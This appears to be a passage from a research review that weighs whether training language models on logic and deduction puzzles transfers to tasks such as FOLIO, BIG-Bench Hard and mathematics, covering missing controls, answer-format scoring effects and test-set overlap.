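A test of transfer should include another copy of the model trained on an equal amount of material that isn't logic, because almost any training that makes a model write careful steps might help it on FOLIO. Cao and colleagues didn't set out to make this comparison, but their number sequences come close, since continuing a sequence involves no deduction from premises. Averaged over the training methods and both sources of reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.8 points on FOLIO from deduction puzzles and 2.7 from number sequences, so most of its gain doesn't seem to depend on deduction. Qwen3-8B is a counterexample. When it learned from Llama's reasoning, its average FOLIO score stayed about the same after training on deduction puzzles (up 0.3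 points) but fell by 4.9 points after training on number sequences.

The study should also check whether the model has only learned to format its answers correctly. He et al. found that an earlier paper on SynLogic, a collection of 35 hand-made puzzle types, had underestimated Qwen2.5-7B on BIG-Bench Hard because the scoring program missed many of its answers. A clearer prompt and more flexible scoring raised the model's three-example score from 62.7% to 70.4% without any training. This 7.7-point gain is nearly as large as the 9.3 points that training on ReSyn added when the prompt contained no examples.

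Overlap between the test problems and the pretraining data, the text a model learned from before any fine-tuning, is harder to check. AIME 2024, for instance, took place months before Qwen2.5 came out, so its problems could be in that model's pretraining data. Overlap alone can't explain why a model does better after fine-tuning, because it had already learned from the same text. But fine-tuning might help it recall a solution it had half memorised, which would look like better reasoning. The practical solution is to write or generate new test problems.

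| Study | Equal training on other material | Check for answer format | Check for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | No | Partly, by comparing with worked examples | No |
| *Logical Phase Transitions* | No | Partly, by recovering badly formatted answers | No |
| Cao and colleagues | Partly, with number sequences | Yes, a model compares answers in any format | No |
| Thatikonda and colleagues | No | Yes, by counting readable formulas | No |
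| Vossel and colleagues | No | No | No |
| He and colleagues | No | Yes, with flexible scoring | Partly, between the training puzzles and GSM8K |

To show robustness, a study must also test models on changed versions of the new domain's problems, and none of the six studies did. A model trained on ReSyn may solve more GSM8K problems and still fail on reworded versions of them, and these results don't show how often that happens.

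### Does logic training help in general?

Gains from logic training could carry over to other domains because different kinds of reasoning share some of the same skills. Logic and mathematics problems both require a model to keep track of what it has established, try out possibilities and detect contradictions. If training improves those skills, the benefit should extend well beyond logic. The ReSyn results on mathematics fit this argument, as do Cao and colleagues' results on FOLIO, where 14 of the 16 deduction set-ups improved on English stories after training on formulas. He and colleagues also cite earlier projects, including Logic-RL, in which training on one or a few kinds of puzzle carried over to competition mathematics.

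Training on more kinds of puzzle seems to help, as it should if the model is learning something general. With the total held at about 16,000 problems, training on 400 kinds of puzzle gave 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 69.9% for 100 kinds and 71.2% for 25. Some of these differences are probably chance, since 100 kinds gave a lower score than 25, but 400 kinds did better than both by at least four points.

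Sceptics can point out that the gains are unreliable and often easy to get in other ways. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, logic training lowered a model's average on everyday reasoning in more than half of the set-ups. For Qwen on Multi-LogiEval, a few examples in a prompt recovered most of the benefit of training. Neither should happen if logic training strengthened a general ability. In FineLogic's tests, the right answer could be read from the models' internal activity hardly any earlier in a solution after training than before. That suggests that the models had learned to write out steps more reliably, without becoming better at working out the answer in advance.

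That last finding is a weaker objection than it sounds, since writing out reliable steps is most of what we want from a reasoning model. The losses are a more serious objection, because they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the model, the training method and the source of the reasoning, so a gain in one set-up doesn't reliably predict a gain in another. Training on varied problems with checked answers probably improves reasoning in several domains, at least for models of this size, but there is much less reason to think that deduction problems help more than other kinds.

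An experiment could settle much of this by training one copy of a model on deduction problems and a second on equally many arithmetic or programming problems, with the same method and answer format, and leaving a third untrained. All three would then answer new contract questions in several wordings, with the contract's terms defined so that the answers don't depend on interpretation. If the deduction copy solved more questions than the second copy in every wording, deduction training would have a benefit that the other training lacks. If the two improved equally over the untrained copy, the benefit would come from practice at reasoning of any kind. If the deduction copy did better only on the original wording, its accuracy would have carried over to contracts, but its robustness to rewording would not.
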